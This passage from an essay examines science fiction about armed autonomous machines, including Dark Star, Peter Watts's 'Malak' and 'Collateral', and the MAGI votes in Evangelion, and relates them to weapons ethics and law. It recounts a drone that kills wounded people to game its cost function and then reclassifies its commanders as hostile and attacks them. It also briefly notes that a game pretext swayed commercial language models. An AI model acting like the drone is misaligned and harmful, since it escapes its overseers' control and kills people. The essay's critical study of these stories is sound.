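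Doolittle's argument that inputs may be false gives the bomb as much reason to distrust his request to stop as to distrust the order to explode. Doubt made the bomb wait, but it had no rule to hold fire when in doubt, so it fell back on the purpose its makers had built in. A weapon with a firm default to hold fire would not have needed Doolittle's argument.

Like the geth, the bomb needs a lot of time to consider the matter. It also changes its conclusion without learning anything new about its target. In Orlov's account of the submarine B-59, a respected colleague prevented an attack by persuasion, and a weapon that could respond to reasons might sometimes be talked out of attacking too. But such a weapon can also be argued into firing, and an enemy may be better at arguing than its operators. The pretext of a game was enough to sway several commercial language models, though it was a far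 weaker argument than Doolittle's.

### Civilian deaths as a cost

Peter Watts's science fiction story *Malak* is about an armed drone called Azrael that has no conscious mind and never debates anything. Its software marks friendly people green, neutral people blue and hostile people red. An update gives each blue death a negative value, so the drone begins to calculate the expected civilian harm of every attack. At first, the calculation does not affect its actions. Once its predictions come within 18% of the actual harm, it can abort an attack when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, unless its commanders override it.

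Azrael first uses this power when its target is a military vehicle about ten metres from a medical tent. It reports unacceptable collateral damage, its commanders tell it to attack anyway and confirm the order once, and it obeys. They let some later aborts stand and overrule others, but they never overrule a decision to attack. From this pattern, the drone learns to hesitate before aborting, but not before attacking. In a later battle, another drone with the same software also tries to abort, hesitates because it expects to be overruled, and is shot down without firing. Two drones without the update survive unharmed.

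This reverses the arrangement in Arkin's ethical governor, which makes an attack easier to stop than to force. It also shows that how people use a rule can matter more than the rule itself. Azrael's commanders can correct it in either direction, but every correction they make favours attacking, and a system that learns from those corrections will become more likely to attack. An armed force could check for this in real weapons by counting how often its officers reverse decisions to attack and how often they reverse decisions to hold fire.

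Azrael also learns to associate the cries of wounded people with failed missions. Its software already counts the badly wounded as dead, so killing them stops the cries without adding to the attack's total in the cost function. Azrael fires on them, and its commanders don't respond.

By the end, the drone has a rule that anyone who attacks six or more neutral people is hostile. It can't distinguish attacking people from overriding an abort that would have spared them, so it reclassifies its own commanders as hostile. It flies towards their base with a small nuclear weapon, staying at a low altitude where no override has ever reached it. In Lightspeed Magazine's *Author Spotlight*, Watts says he wanted to avoid the cliché of an AI that transcends its program. In his account, the drone never rebels but finds a way to achieve ethical goals within its mathematical constraints.

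Of these stories, *Malak* is the closest to how engineers build weapons, because its drone compares numbers. The ending depends on the drone continuing to learn in the field and being able to apply its rules to its own commanders. Arkin and colleagues ruled out letting the governor's rules change through learning during a mission. A fixed rule would have saved the base, but it would not have stopped the commanders from overriding the drone only when it decided to spare people.

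### What the stories add to the debate

Lawyers have used some of this fiction to think about real weapons. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Literature* (2012), a post on an international-law blog, brought *Malak* into a discussion of battlefield robots and highlighted the two quotations that open the story. One is from a 2008 report on the ethics of military robots, which says the aim should be a machine that behaves better than human soldiers, not an infallible one. The other is the Pentagon's statement that collateral damage is lawful if it is not excessive. Watts imagines what happens when engineers put both ideas into one formula.

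Schotland argues in *Out of the Loop* that war fiction can complement law and social science by making readers imagine the consequences of a policy. Her main example is another Watts story, "Collateral" (2014), about Nandita Becker, a soldier with machine parts who kills eight students in a fishing boat. A military lawyer prepares to argue that the system can't be at fault for failing to recognize a kind of boat nobody expected in the area. The army then removes Becker's capacity for guilt, which makes her 600 milliseconds faster. She later murders a sympathetic journalist because she calculates that the outrage will set back the programme and save more lives than are lost.

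In "Collateral", the army treats dissent inside a single unit much as the Ones treat the Raiders. It regards Becker's remorse as a delay in the targeting process and has surgeons remove it. Schotland uses the story mainly to show how officials can present a killing by a half-human weapon as an equipment failure for which nobody is held responsible. Because Becker is a person with implants, the story is more relevant to responsibility than to how machines reach decisions together.

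Close reading of this kind can clarify a problem, but it doesn't show whether fiction changes policy. Some stories have become common reference points. According to a post on the TeachPrivacy blog, it is hard to imagine discussing AI predictions about human behaviour without mentioning *Minority Report*, the 2002 film of Dick's story. In the film, there is no minority report about Anderton, so people who know only the film may miss Dick's point about reports that agree for different reasons. Armed forces also commission stories about future wars, but no commissioned story about machines that disagree over an attack seems to have become part of this debate.

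*Dark Star* and the geth in *Mass Effect 2* could give people the wrong idea of how groups of armed machines make decisions. The ships in the missile defence simulation compared bids, and a threshold rule only counts votes. Neither process includes a reason that another unit could accept or reject. Someone who has played *Mass Effect 2* might expect a drone's warning about an ambulance to be considered, when the software may have merged the drone's label with two others before any person saw it. This criticism applies less to *Malak* and to the Magi's self-destruct vote, which an engineer could reproduce with three computers and a counter.

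The objection is also weaker than it was ten years ago, because language-model agents do exchange arguments in words and sometimes change their answers as a result. But in the experiments on conformity, a lone model with the right answer often gave it up. These stories mostly overlook that kind of failure. Casper keeps refusing, and Legion's 571 losing votes remain in the count. Dick came closest to depicting this failure with his sequence of reports, each shaped by the ones before it.

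People have begun to build these fictional designs with AI models. The *MAGI System* app sends a user's question to OpenAI's software and returns the views of three simulated supercomputers named after those in *Evangelion*. It assigns logic to Casper, empathy to Balthasar and intuition to Melchior. An optional fourth computer can draw on fields such as military strategy. If the same model plays every part, the three may agree only because they make the same mistake.
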